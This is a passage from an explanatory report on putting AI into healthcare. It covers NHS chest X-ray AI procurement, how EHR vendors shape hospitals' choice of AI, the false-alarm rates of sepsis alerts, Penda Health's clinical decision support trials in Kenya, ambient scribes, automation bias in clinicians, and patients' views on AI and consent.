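| First network | March 2024 | September to December 2024 | 6 to 9 |
| Second network | May 2024 | July to December 2024 | 2 to 7 |
| Third network | September 2024 | January 2025 | 4 |

Each network received between four and nine bids. The hospital staff who judged them had to read large amounts of technical material, and some doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell the bids apart. Losing suppliers asked for explanations, alleged bias or brought legal challenges. The networks had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. Some chose one trust to lead and asked the rest to adopt its contract, while in others every trust did its own contracting, which added several weeks.

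After the contract was signed, the main problem was that the trusts had different systems for storing scans and for listing the ones that needed a report, so engineers often had to repeat the work of connecting the product at each trust. One network had already given all its trusts the same systems and avoided this. Another used the programme to move its trusts to a shared imaging system, which may help with future products but delayed this one.

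Each trust also had its own safety and data protection procedures, and many would not or could not accept forms written for another trust. Some approval committees met infrequently. At one trust, the clinical safety officer joined an extended project meeting to go through the list of hazards with the team, and approval came faster.

Having a project manager made a large difference. Trusts without one relied on clinicians and IT staff who already had full-time jobs, and the service was under particular strain in winter. In Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview about the second phase of the research, the evaluators say that some sites started late because non-specialists were in charge of installation.

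The programme shows what can delay a product when someone else has paid for it. A lack of money may still have contributed, because the trusts were short of staff time and a larger grant could have bought some. The original timetable was also unrealistic, which explains part of the gap between plan and outcome. The ten networks that took part may give too favourable a picture, since one of the two that declined was having extensive trouble with installation.

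### Later results from the programme

By July 2026 the NHS was using AI at 64 trusts and on one in three chest X-rays in England, according to Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026). Nearly all the trusts in the original programme therefore seem to have started using AI, about two and a half years late, though at least one had to stop because its supplier went bankrupt. The government has promised another £20 million to bring AI to every English trust by 2029.

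It is less clear whether the installations were worth the trouble. In the UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, ministers said that radiologists using the software took an average of four days to analyse scans, compared with eight days "for the most complex cases previously". An average for all scans should be lower than a figure for the hardest ones, so this comparison is weak evidence that the software saved time.

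Where the evaluators could measure it, the software gave priority to about 90% of the images that raised a high suspicion of cancer. But the number of people sent for follow-up rose at some trusts and fell at others. The programme appeared to save money overall, with a negligible gain in patients' health. In a separate randomised trial at five trusts, led by the London hospital trust UCLH with two universities, using AI to put abnormal X-rays first did not significantly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis (UCLH, 2026).

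Many trusts could not have worked out the effect themselves. One evaluator, Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, was most surprised by "how poorly equipped many trusts are in being able to monitor impact", according to the Nuffield Trust. NHS England had apparently not considered trusts' ability to do this when it chose which sites to fund.

### The EHR vendor's advantage

Imaging software can often work through the hospital's imaging system, but a sepsis model or an ambient scribe usually needs the EHR. American rules require certified EHRs to let other software read common kinds of data through a standard interface. A sepsis model may also need a nurse's latest measurements within minutes and permission to put a warning on the nurse's screen. For these, its developer may need the EHR vendor's own interfaces and technical help, at the vendor's prices.

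The same vendor may sell a competing product. Epic has supplied predictive models for years, and in August 2025 it announced its own scribe. Its customers were already buying scribes from other companies through Epic's online marketplace.

A hospital may pass over a better outside product because it costs more to install than one built into the hospital's EHR. Suppose an outside model is worth $250,000 a year to a hospital but costs $100,000 in staff time to install, while the EHR vendor's model is worth $180,000 a year and costs almost nothing to switch on. After installation costs, the built-in model is worth more in the first year ($180,000 versus $150,000), but the outside model is worth more over three years ($650,000 versus $540,000). A hospital that has to balance its budget this year will probably choose the built-in one.

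EHR vendors have a good case for built-in tools. The hospital already has a contract with the vendor and has reviewed its security. Patient data doesn't have to go to another company, and the results appear in software clinicians already have open. When the vendor updates the EHR, it can make sure its own models still work. These advantages matter most to hospitals with few IT staff. But a hospital may skip local testing because a tool is easy to install, as with Epic's sepsis model, and each built-in tool makes it harder to change vendors later.

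In a 2026 survey by Qventus, 74% of hospital IT leaders named dependence on their EHR vendor as an obstacle. Qventus sells AI software that competes with the vendors' tools, so it has a commercial interest in that answer.

### Do hospitals with Epic use more AI because of Epic?

In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI integrated with their EHR, according to federal figures, and 31.5% used generative AI in this way, according to Everson and colleagues. Of the hospitals with predictive AI, 80% got at least some of their models from their EHR vendor. Use varied widely between types of hospital:

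| Type of hospital | Predictive AI in the EHR | Generative AI in the EHR |
|---|---|---|
| Epic customers | 90% | 49% |
| Customers of other vendors | 50% | About 13% |
| Members of a hospital group | 86% | 39% |
| Independent | 37% | 16% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 42% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 27% |

These gaps do not prove that Epic causes hospitals to use AI, because they may reflect hospital size. Suppose that 90% of large hospitals and 40% of small ones use AI, whichever EHR they have. If 80% of Epic's customers are large, 80% of its customers would use AI (0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 40). If only 30% of other vendors' customers are large, 55% of their customers would use AI (0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 40). The gap would be 25 percentage points even though the choice of EHR had no effect.

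Everson and colleagues adjusted for such differences. Before adjustment, 76% of Epic's customers used generative AI or planned to within a year, compared with 38% of customers of Oracle, the next largest vendor. After adjustment, that gap fell from 38 percentage points to 22. The gap between independent hospitals and those in a group almost disappeared, falling from 36 points to a statistically insignificant 2.

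However, adjustment can remove too much or too little. Everson and colleagues also adjusted for hospitals' experience with predictive AI. If Epic makes predictive AI easier to install, and that experience leads hospitals to try generative AI, the adjusted figure leaves out part of Epic's effect. The figure could also still include the influence of things the survey did not measure, such as an ambitious IT department, that might lead a hospital to choose both Epic and AI. Following hospitals that switch vendors would give better evidence.

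A newer survey, which hospitals answered between April and October 2025, also found a gap of about 20 points between Epic's customers and others after adjustment, for both predictive and generative AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals used some AI and 77% used generative AI. The previous year's figure of 31.5% counted only generative AI integrated with the EHR. By that measure, use almost doubled to 61% in 2025. Members of hospital groups remained ahead of independent hospitals after adjustment, by 24 points for predictive AI and 16 for generative AI. This analysis did not adjust for experience with predictive AI, which may explain the different result.

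In the same survey, the EHR vendor's advantage depended on the task. Of the hospitals that used AI to write messages to patients, 77% relied entirely on their EHR vendor's tools, but 73% of those that used it to help interpret images relied entirely on other sources. Of the hospitals that had generative AI, 85% got at least some of it from outside companies and 61% from EHR vendors. The EHR vendors' share may have risen since then, because Epic now has its own AI scribe.

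Differences in wealth and ownership matter even among hospitals with the same EHR. *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026) found that 62.6% of Epic's hospital customers had adopted an ambient scribe by June 2025. After adjustment, the share was 70.2% among non-profit hospitals and 28.8% among for-profit ones. It was 67.6% in the most profitable quarter of hospitals and 58.0% in the least profitable quarter. (The researchers counted every hospital in a health system that had a scribe or was still installing one, so fewer hospitals were probably using one routinely.)

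### What small and rural hospitals lack

A small rural hospital may have only a few IT staff and nobody trained to evaluate a model. In 2024, 50% of critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, used predictive AI, compared with 80% of other hospitals. In 2025, they were still 8 percentage points less likely to use it after adjustment, but they were about as likely as other hospitals to use generative AI. One possible reason is that an AI scribe, which is generative, needs less data from the EHR than a predictive model for sepsis does.

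Several schemes let small hospitals borrow expertise or share its cost. Under Epic's Community Connect programme, a large health system extends its EHR to smaller hospitals and helps run it. The smaller hospitals can then use models that the larger system has already installed, though it will have tested them on different patients. The Health AI Partnership, a group of American health systems and researchers, has helped some community hospitals and clinics assess AI products. A five-year, $50 billion federal rural health programme also lets states spend some of the money on technology, including AI. Little published evidence shows whether any of these schemes shortens installation.

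England has tried central support on a larger scale. Computer Weekly reports that the government and NHS England set up the NHS AI Lab in 2019 with an initial £143.5 million to support research, development and use. The chest X-ray programme then let trusts share the work of choosing a supplier and exchange advice at weekly national meetings. But individual trusts still had to do most of the work after the contract. The network whose trusts already used the same imaging systems could design a way of prioritising scans once and introduce it in every trust. This suggests that small hospitals would gain more from sharing IT systems and safety approvals than from buying AI together.

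## When does AI help clinicians, and when does it get in their way?

An accurate model helps a patient only when a clinician notices its output, judges it and acts on it. Clinicians may ignore good advice because they have seen so many false alarms, or receive it too late to use it. They may also trust the software too much and follow it when it is wrong.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model detects it with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity:

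| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| No sepsis | 98 | 882 | 980 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts (14%) are right. A more sensitive model would hardly raise that share, because even if it caught all 20 sepsis cases, only 17% of its alerts would be right. Specificity matters far more, because the false alarms come from the 980 patients without sepsis. It would have to rise from 90% to about 98.4% for half the alerts to be right.

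If a nurse needs five minutes to check each alert, the 114 alerts take nine and a half hours, and more than eight of those hours go to false alarms. Staff who learn that six in seven alerts are false start to dismiss them unread, which is known as alert fatigue. If they ignore half of all alerts, the hospital acts on eight cases of sepsis instead of 16, and the system's effective sensitivity falls from 80% to 40% even though the software is the same.

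A model that recalculates its score every few minutes can raise many alarms for one patient. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* evaluates Epic's current sepsis model by patient and by individual prediction. Of the patients the model flagged, 14.5% had sepsis, but when every prediction was counted separately, about 4% of the alerts were correct.

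### Epic's first sepsis model and TREWS

Epic's original sepsis model did badly when researchers at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the model raised alerts in 18% of 38,455 hospital stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. About one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis, and in most of those, doctors had already given antibiotics in good time. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not treated promptly, one for every 38 flagged stays.

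Epic's own results were better partly because it used a different definition of sepsis. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it dated the onset of sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise the alarm because a doctor already suspected an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, an October 2026 article, cites later research in which the model's accuracy was 87% over the whole hospital stay but 53%, close to guesswork, before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

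Before the study came out, the Michigan hospital had already paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*. This was in April 2020, a few weeks after the hospital's first Covid-19 admission. The pandemic had filled the wards with very sick patients, so even correct alerts may have been more than the staff could handle.

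The usual contrast is with the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). Its developers at Johns Hopkins University followed its use at five hospitals for two years, in studies published in 2022. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that TREWS raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 patient encounters, or about 7%. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of the alerts, whereas they respond to between 6% and 45% of alerts from most such systems. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

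Among patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged before they had received antibiotics, mortality was 18.7% lower if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. This does not show that TREWS caused the improvement. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that a late confirmation may be a sign of an overstretched team, whose patients would do worse with or without an alert. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were but could not measure everything. All the patients had an alert, so the study compared fast responses with slow ones, not care with TREWS and care without it. Some of the researchers also work for Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

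The best trial evidence for sepsis alerts is for a system that used no AI. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues introduced alerts to 45 hospital wards in Saudi Arabia in random order. The alerts followed a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. The trial, published in 2024, covered about 60,000 patients and found that the risk of death in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts, after adjustment. An alert can therefore save lives without a sophisticated model if staff are able to respond to it.

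### Epic's second sepsis model

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, including Michigan. The new version beat the original at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. For the cases it caught, it typically gave a warning 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first showed signs of suspecting sepsis, such as ordering antibiotics.

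Most of its alerts are still false. When the researchers set each hospital's threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop it in the next 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or get far too many alerts. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the number of alerts but not make them more accurate.

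Wong and colleagues did not study whether the new model saves lives. Epic told them that 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original.

### Redesigning alerts in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of low-cost clinics in Kenya, has published an unusually detailed account of how it made AI alerts useful. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and treat almost every kind of illness. In 2024 Penda gave them a button in the EHR to ask a language model for advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda rebuilt the tool, AI Consult, to check every visit automatically.

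The new version reads the notes as the clinician works and displays one of three colours. Green means it has found no problem. Yellow is a bell the clinician can open or ignore. Red is a pop-up for serious risks, and the clinician must acknowledge the pop-up but does not have to act on it.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how the details changed in testing:

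- Penda first planned to run the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and felt awkward about reversing it. The check now runs whenever the clinician finishes a section of the notes.
- Early versions raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that no busy clinic could fill. Penda relaxed that threshold but kept red alerts for missing vital signs.
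- Without a green tick, clinicians waited to see whether a warning was coming.
- The tool slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Engineers cut the average response to under three seconds, and Penda chose a fast model over ones that reason for longer.

From January to April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. For the other half it ran silently, so researchers could see which alerts those clinicians would have received. In the first month, clinicians with AI Consult left a serious problem unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as the other group.

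Penda then started coaching its clinicians. Respected colleagues in each clinic showed them real cases where an alert had improved care, and managers told each clinician how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with others'. Staff who had been writing their notes after the patient left learned to write them during the visit. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20%, while it stayed at 40% in the group without the tool. Clinicians also began making fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of visits that triggered a red alert on the first check fell from 45% to 35%.

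Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the notes, without knowing which group each came from, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group after coaching began. In the first month, the reduction in treatment errors had been only 4%, too small to distinguish from chance. But the median visit took 16.4 minutes in the AI group, compared with 13.0 in the other group.

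OpenAI made the underlying model, paid for the study, helped analyse it and chose the reviewers. The reviewers judged only the written notes, so some of the improvement may be better note-taking. Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda phoned them about a week later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later, larger test of patient benefit, a randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. An expert panel found treatment failures, such as death or unresolved symptoms, within 14 days in 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI Consult and 2.0% of the rest. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were instead about 23% lower in the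 AI group, but the result was still compatible with no effect.

The trial confirmed that clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Visits with the tool were still slightly longer, but the median rounded to 11 minutes in both groups. The AI cost four cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics. A co-author told Michigan Public in *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that a trial would need about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference in outcomes, because serious failures are rare in primary care.

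Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told the broadcaster about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. The tool showed a yellow alert about his fast heart rate, with advice to check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She finds the tool's advice helpful about half the time. A tool like this could be worth having even if it helped only a few such children a year, but a trial of 10,000 patients would probably not detect that benefit.

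### Timing, recipients and the effort of dismissing an alert

The earliest alert isn't always the most useful. TREWS could have warned doctors sooner, but its developers made it wait for a sign of organ damage because doctors wanted to confirm the warning by examining the patient. Penda's alerts came too late, so it moved them earlier. Both teams wanted to reach clinicians when they could check the advice and still change the decision.

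It also matters who receives the output. In a 2022 randomised trial at MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues tested Epic's original sepsis model, which had done badly at Michigan. For about half of 598 emergency department patients, the alert went to the doctors and to a pharmacist who could help get antibiotics to the bedside. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours for these patients and 3.0 hours for those without the alert. The model may have worked better in Cleveland, but it also helped that someone who received the alert had a specific job to do.

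Clinicians resent alerts that keep appearing after they have responded. The sepsis alert that TREWS replaced prompted doctors to repeat a blood test each time they opened a patient's chart, even after they had recorded that the patient didn't have sepsis. One called it "irritating". In TREWS they can confirm an alert, dismiss it or pause it until they know more. A single click should be enough to reject a minor suggestion, but that may be too easy when the warning is about a baby with low oxygen.

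Explanations seem to matter less than many researchers expected. TREWS listed the measurements behind each alert and starred the most important. But the 13 doctors and seven nurses whom Henry and colleagues interviewed had little time to study these explanations, and most could not say how the model differed from a simple checklist. They came to trust TREWS by watching it work, hearing colleagues recommend it and reading about its validation. The interviews took place at one hospital where TREWS was already popular, so the findings may not apply to clinicians who had given up on it.

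Feedback has to reach the developers as well as the clinicians. TREWS had a button for questions, and its team attended staff meetings and adjusted the system. Penda let clinicians rate each response with a thumbs up or down. About 13% of the ratings were negative in the first two weeks, and 4% to 7% were negative after Penda revised its instructions to the model.

### What nurses do with alerts

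A sepsis alert often means more work for a nurse than for a doctor. The nurse may have to recheck the vital signs, draw blood, decide whether the patient looks ill, find a doctor and record all of it. In TREWS, nurses had their own assessment page, but only doctors and other prescribers could order treatment, so a nurse who believed an alert still had to persuade one of them to order it.

Some hospitals have turned this work into a job. At Duke University's hospital, a nurse assigned to a system called Sepsis Watch monitors the patients at risk and phones the emergency doctor about them. In interviews for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, staff stressed the value of this human contact and the skills the new role required. This arrangement spares the doctors a stream of pop-ups, but the hospital has to pay for the nurse.

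At the University of California, San Diego, a model called COMPOSER sends sepsis alerts to the nurses already looking after the patient. Aaron Boussina and colleagues reported in 2024 that deaths among emergency patients with sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after the model was introduced. They compared periods before and after, so other improvements in care could explain part of the fall.

Nurses rarely have much say in how these systems work. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* (Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 93 studies of AI for nursing, which found that developers had largely left nurses out of the design and had tested only 7% of the technologies in real care. In another study it cites, 58% of nursing staff had an unsatisfactory understanding of AI and none had received formal training in it. These figures come from particular hospitals and may not apply elsewhere.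 But in Michigan it was nurses who noticed that the sepsis alerts had become excessive, and a developer might have learned this sooner by asking them.

### Do ambient scribes save time?

An AI scribe does not interrupt anyone, so it avoids alert fatigue. Clinicians still have to check its notes, which uses up some of the time it saves.

Two American randomised trials published in 2025 found modest benefits. At the University of California, Los Angeles, Paul Lukac and colleagues assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to their usual methods for two months. One scribe, Nabla, cut the time doctors spent on each note by 9.5% compared with the control group. The other, made by Microsoft, made no significant difference. If a note normally takes five minutes and a doctor sees 20 patients a day, a 9.5% cut saves about nine and a half minutes a day. The doctors used the scribes in only about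 a third of their visits, so regular users may have saved more.

At the University of Wisconsin, Majid Afshar and colleagues gave 66 clinicians a scribe called Abridge, with groups starting at different times over 24 weeks. With the scribe, clinicians spent about 30 minutes less on documentation each day, and their burnout score fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. The Los Angeles trial also found small improvements in burnout. Clinicians in both trials knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced how they rated their own burnout.

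Users tend to estimate larger time savings than the trials found. *Listening in* (Hsu, Leonard and colleagues, 2026) surveyed surgeons who treat bone and soft-tissue cancers, and 40% of those with a scribe said it saved them one to two hours per clinic day. The trials are better evidence, because only 16% of the surgeons answered the survey, 17 respondents had a scribe, and nobody timed them.

Doctors in the Los Angeles trial reported that the notes occasionally contained clinically significant errors, most often omissions, which are harder to catch than invented details. A doctor will probably notice if the note lists a drug she has never heard of, but if it leaves out the patient's remark about chest pain, nothing on the screen looks wrong. To catch the omission, she has to remember the remark, and one purpose of a scribe is to let doctors rely less on memory.

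### When clinicians follow wrong advice

Experiments can measure automation bias directly by giving clinicians advice the researchers know is wrong. In a 2023 study, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 12 of them wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

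| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group answered incorrectly more than half the time when the supposed AI was wrong. The researchers may have chosen harder mammograms for the wrong suggestions, and nobody's health depended on the answers, so the size of the effect in a real clinic is uncertain.

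In another 2023 experiment, explanations did little to protect clinicians from a biased model's errors. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients who were struggling to breathe. The clinicians got 73% of the diagnoses right without AI. A normal model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 if it also highlighted the part of the X-ray it had relied on. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. Accuracy fell by 9.1 points even with highlighting, which often showed that the biased model was relying on something irrelevant.

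Even doctors trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to check a language model's answers. Half received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases and scored 73%. The other half received advice without those errors and scored 85%.

### Does AI make doctors less skilled?

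Clinicians who rely on AI may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the camera moves.

Four Polish centres began using this kind of AI in some colonoscopies in late 2021. Researchers studied only the colonoscopies done without it. In the three months before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant and remained after adjustment for age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

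The researchers suggested that the doctors had become less attentive when no software was helping them. Critics replied that other things had changed too. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, also below the original 28.4%. If the doctors had only become worse at working without the software, the rate with it should have been at least as high as before. The lower rate suggests that the later patients had fewer adenomas to find, or that the extra workload affected every examination.

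The study also lasted only a few months and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Its findings justify a proper trial but do not establish that AI damaged anyone's skill. At Penda, clinicians made fewer initial mistakes as the months went by. The results may differ because AI Consult reviews a decision the clinician has already made, whereas the colonoscopy software points to the answer while the doctor is still looking.

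Trainees could be more vulnerable, because they may never acquire the skill at all. Five of the surgeons in Hsu and colleagues' survey worried that scribes would interfere with training, since junior doctors learn to decide what matters by writing notes. *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 23 Chinese health workers, ten of them nurses, lists over-reliance and declining skills among the main concerns. No long-term study has yet compared trainees who learned with AI to those who learned without it.

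### Does a doctor with AI beat AI alone?

If doctors and AI make different mistakes, a doctor who uses AI should do better than either alone. In most trials with written cases, doctors did better with a language model than without one, but no better than the model by itself.

| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues (2024), 50 American doctors | 74% | 76% | 92% |
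| Everett and colleagues (2025), 70 American clinicians | 75% | 82% to 85% | About 90% |
| Qazi and colleagues (2026), 58 Pakistani doctors | 43% | 71% | About 83% |

The scores come from different cases and marking schemes, so only the figures within a row are comparable. In the first trial, GPT-4 made no significant difference to the doctors' scores. Many treated it like a search engine and asked narrow questions, while the researchers gave it the whole case. In the second, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they first formed their own. The doctors in the third had 20 hours of training in how to use AI, which may be why they gained so much. They did better than the AI in 31% of cases, often because a detail of the patient's situation changed the diagnosis. A better way of combining the two could therefore, in principle, beat both.

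In a 2025 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher on treatment decisions than doctors without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Newer models would probably do better on their own than the models in these trials, but nobody knows whether doctors would use them better.

Written cases also make the AI look better than it would in practice, because someone has already examined the patient, asked the right questions and left out most of what was irrelevant. As an emergency doctor told Henry and colleagues, the system "can't help you with what it can't see". The Penda trial is more realistic because clinical officers had to collect the facts themselves, but it didn't include a group of patients diagnosed by AI alone.

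### Is a human reviewer a sufficient safeguard?

Developers and regulators often rely on a clinician to check the AI's output. Whether this makes care safer depends on how many of the AI's errors the clinician corrects and how many of its correct answers the clinician spoils. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the clinician corrects a share *c* of its errors and wrongly changes a share *r* of its correct answers, the final accuracy is

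*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time, and the clinician corrects half of its errors but changes 10% of its correct answers. The final accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, which is worse than the AI alone. To improve on the AI, the clinician would have to change fewer than 5.6% of its correct answers. This limit is stricter for more accurate AIs. If the AI were right only 60% of the time, the clinician would improve on it by changing fewer than a third of its correct answers.

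The evidence suggests that reviewers are often poor at both rejecting wrong suggestions and accepting good ones. The radiologists in Dratsch's experiment failed to correct most wrong suggestions, and clinicians at Penda rejected many good ones. Agweyu and colleagues had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated 92% of the advice as safe and appropriate and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

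Checking also takes time and a source of information other than the AI. The health workers whom Qiu and colleagues interviewed said they compared the AI's answers with textbooks and recent papers, and trusted it less for complicated or risky decisions. That is sensible, but a nurse with several patients waiting cannot look up every recommendation. A hospital that relies on human review should measure how well it catches errors, for instance by occasionally putting a known error in a test case and recording whether anyone notices.

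Human review works better when the software helps direct people's attention. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, an AI system scored each scan for risk, sent most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas. The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, and they found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

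Some cancers found at screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not necessarily a benefit. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next appointment, and which tend to be more aggressive. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues' *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026) reports the final results for almost 106,000 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that AI was not appreciably worse, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so screening with AI found the extra cancers without causing more false alarms.

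The trial tested one AI product in one country and was not designed to show whether fewer women die. It is still the strongest evidence that AI can reduce clinicians' work without making care worse. Screening is an easier setting than a hospital ward, because the radiologists already had a fixed task and nobody had to interrupt them.

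## How do patients fare when AI enters their care?

Patients may encounter AI when a doctor or nurse uses it in their care, sometimes without telling them, or when they consult a chatbot without a clinician. When a clinician uses the software, they can catch its mistakes, and patients' main concerns are trust and consent. Patients who consult a chatbot alone have to describe the problem, judge the answer and decide what to do.

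### What patients think of doctors who use AI

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30% were comfortable. Views depended on the task, with 78% open to AI translating for a patient (most of them only if a person reviewed the result) and 46% wanting AI to have no part in decisions on insurance claims. People were split on whether AI would improve patients' health (37%) or worsen it (36%), and about half expected it to harm the relationship between patients and doctors.

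Americans' trust in medical AI may be falling. In polls for Ohio State University's medical centre, the share open to AI in their care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026 (HealthDay, *Americans May Be Losing Trust for AI in Health Care*, 2026). But the wording of the question matters a lot. A November survey found that most Americans were comfortable with AI contributing to decisions about their care as long as human oversight remained, and that they were more comfortable than doctors were (Thompson, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, 2026).

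In 2025 Moritz Reis and colleagues showed 1,276 American adults advertisements for family doctors, some of which mentioned that the doctor used AI. Participants rated those doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even when the AI only did administrative work. They were also less willing to book an appointment, scoring between 3.2 and 3.3 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.6 when the advertisement didn't mention AI.

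The effect was smaller when people could judge the work itself. In another 2025 experiment, Joanna Cavalier and colleagues at Duke University asked 1,455 people to rate replies to patients' messages. They preferred AI-drafted replies by about 0.3 points out of five. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered their satisfaction by only about 0.1 points. Neither experiment involved people's own doctors, whom they might trust more to use AI well.

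### Consent to an ambient scribe

Most patients want to know when AI is involved. In the Pew survey, 81% said a provider should tell them if AI analyses their scans, 72% if it takes notes during an appointment and 56% if it schedules one (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). Only 16% thought a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% weren't sure. Since 81% of American hospitals used some AI in 2025, many of those who answered "no" were probably wrong. When asked about control, 63% wanted more say over the use of AI, while 21% were content with the say they had.

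At the start of a visit with an ambient scribe, the clinician usually explains that an AI tool will listen and draft the note, and asks whether the patient agrees. If so, the clinician starts the recording and later notes the agreement in the record. Some clinics rely instead on a registration form or a sign in the waiting room. HIPAA does not generally require consent to use patients' information for their treatment, but about a dozen states require everyone in a private conversation to agree before anyone records it. In England, clinicians can generally rely on implied consent for direct care, so they focus mainly on telling patients about the scribe and letting them object.

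Patients often hear little about how long the company keeps the recording or whether it uses the data to improve its product, and some might not consent if they knew more. In a 2025 study at NYU Langone, a New York health system, Katharine Lawrence and colleagues found that 81.6% of 103 patients would have agreed to an AI scribe after a basic explanation, but only 55.3% after a fuller one that covered the technology, data storage and the companies involved.

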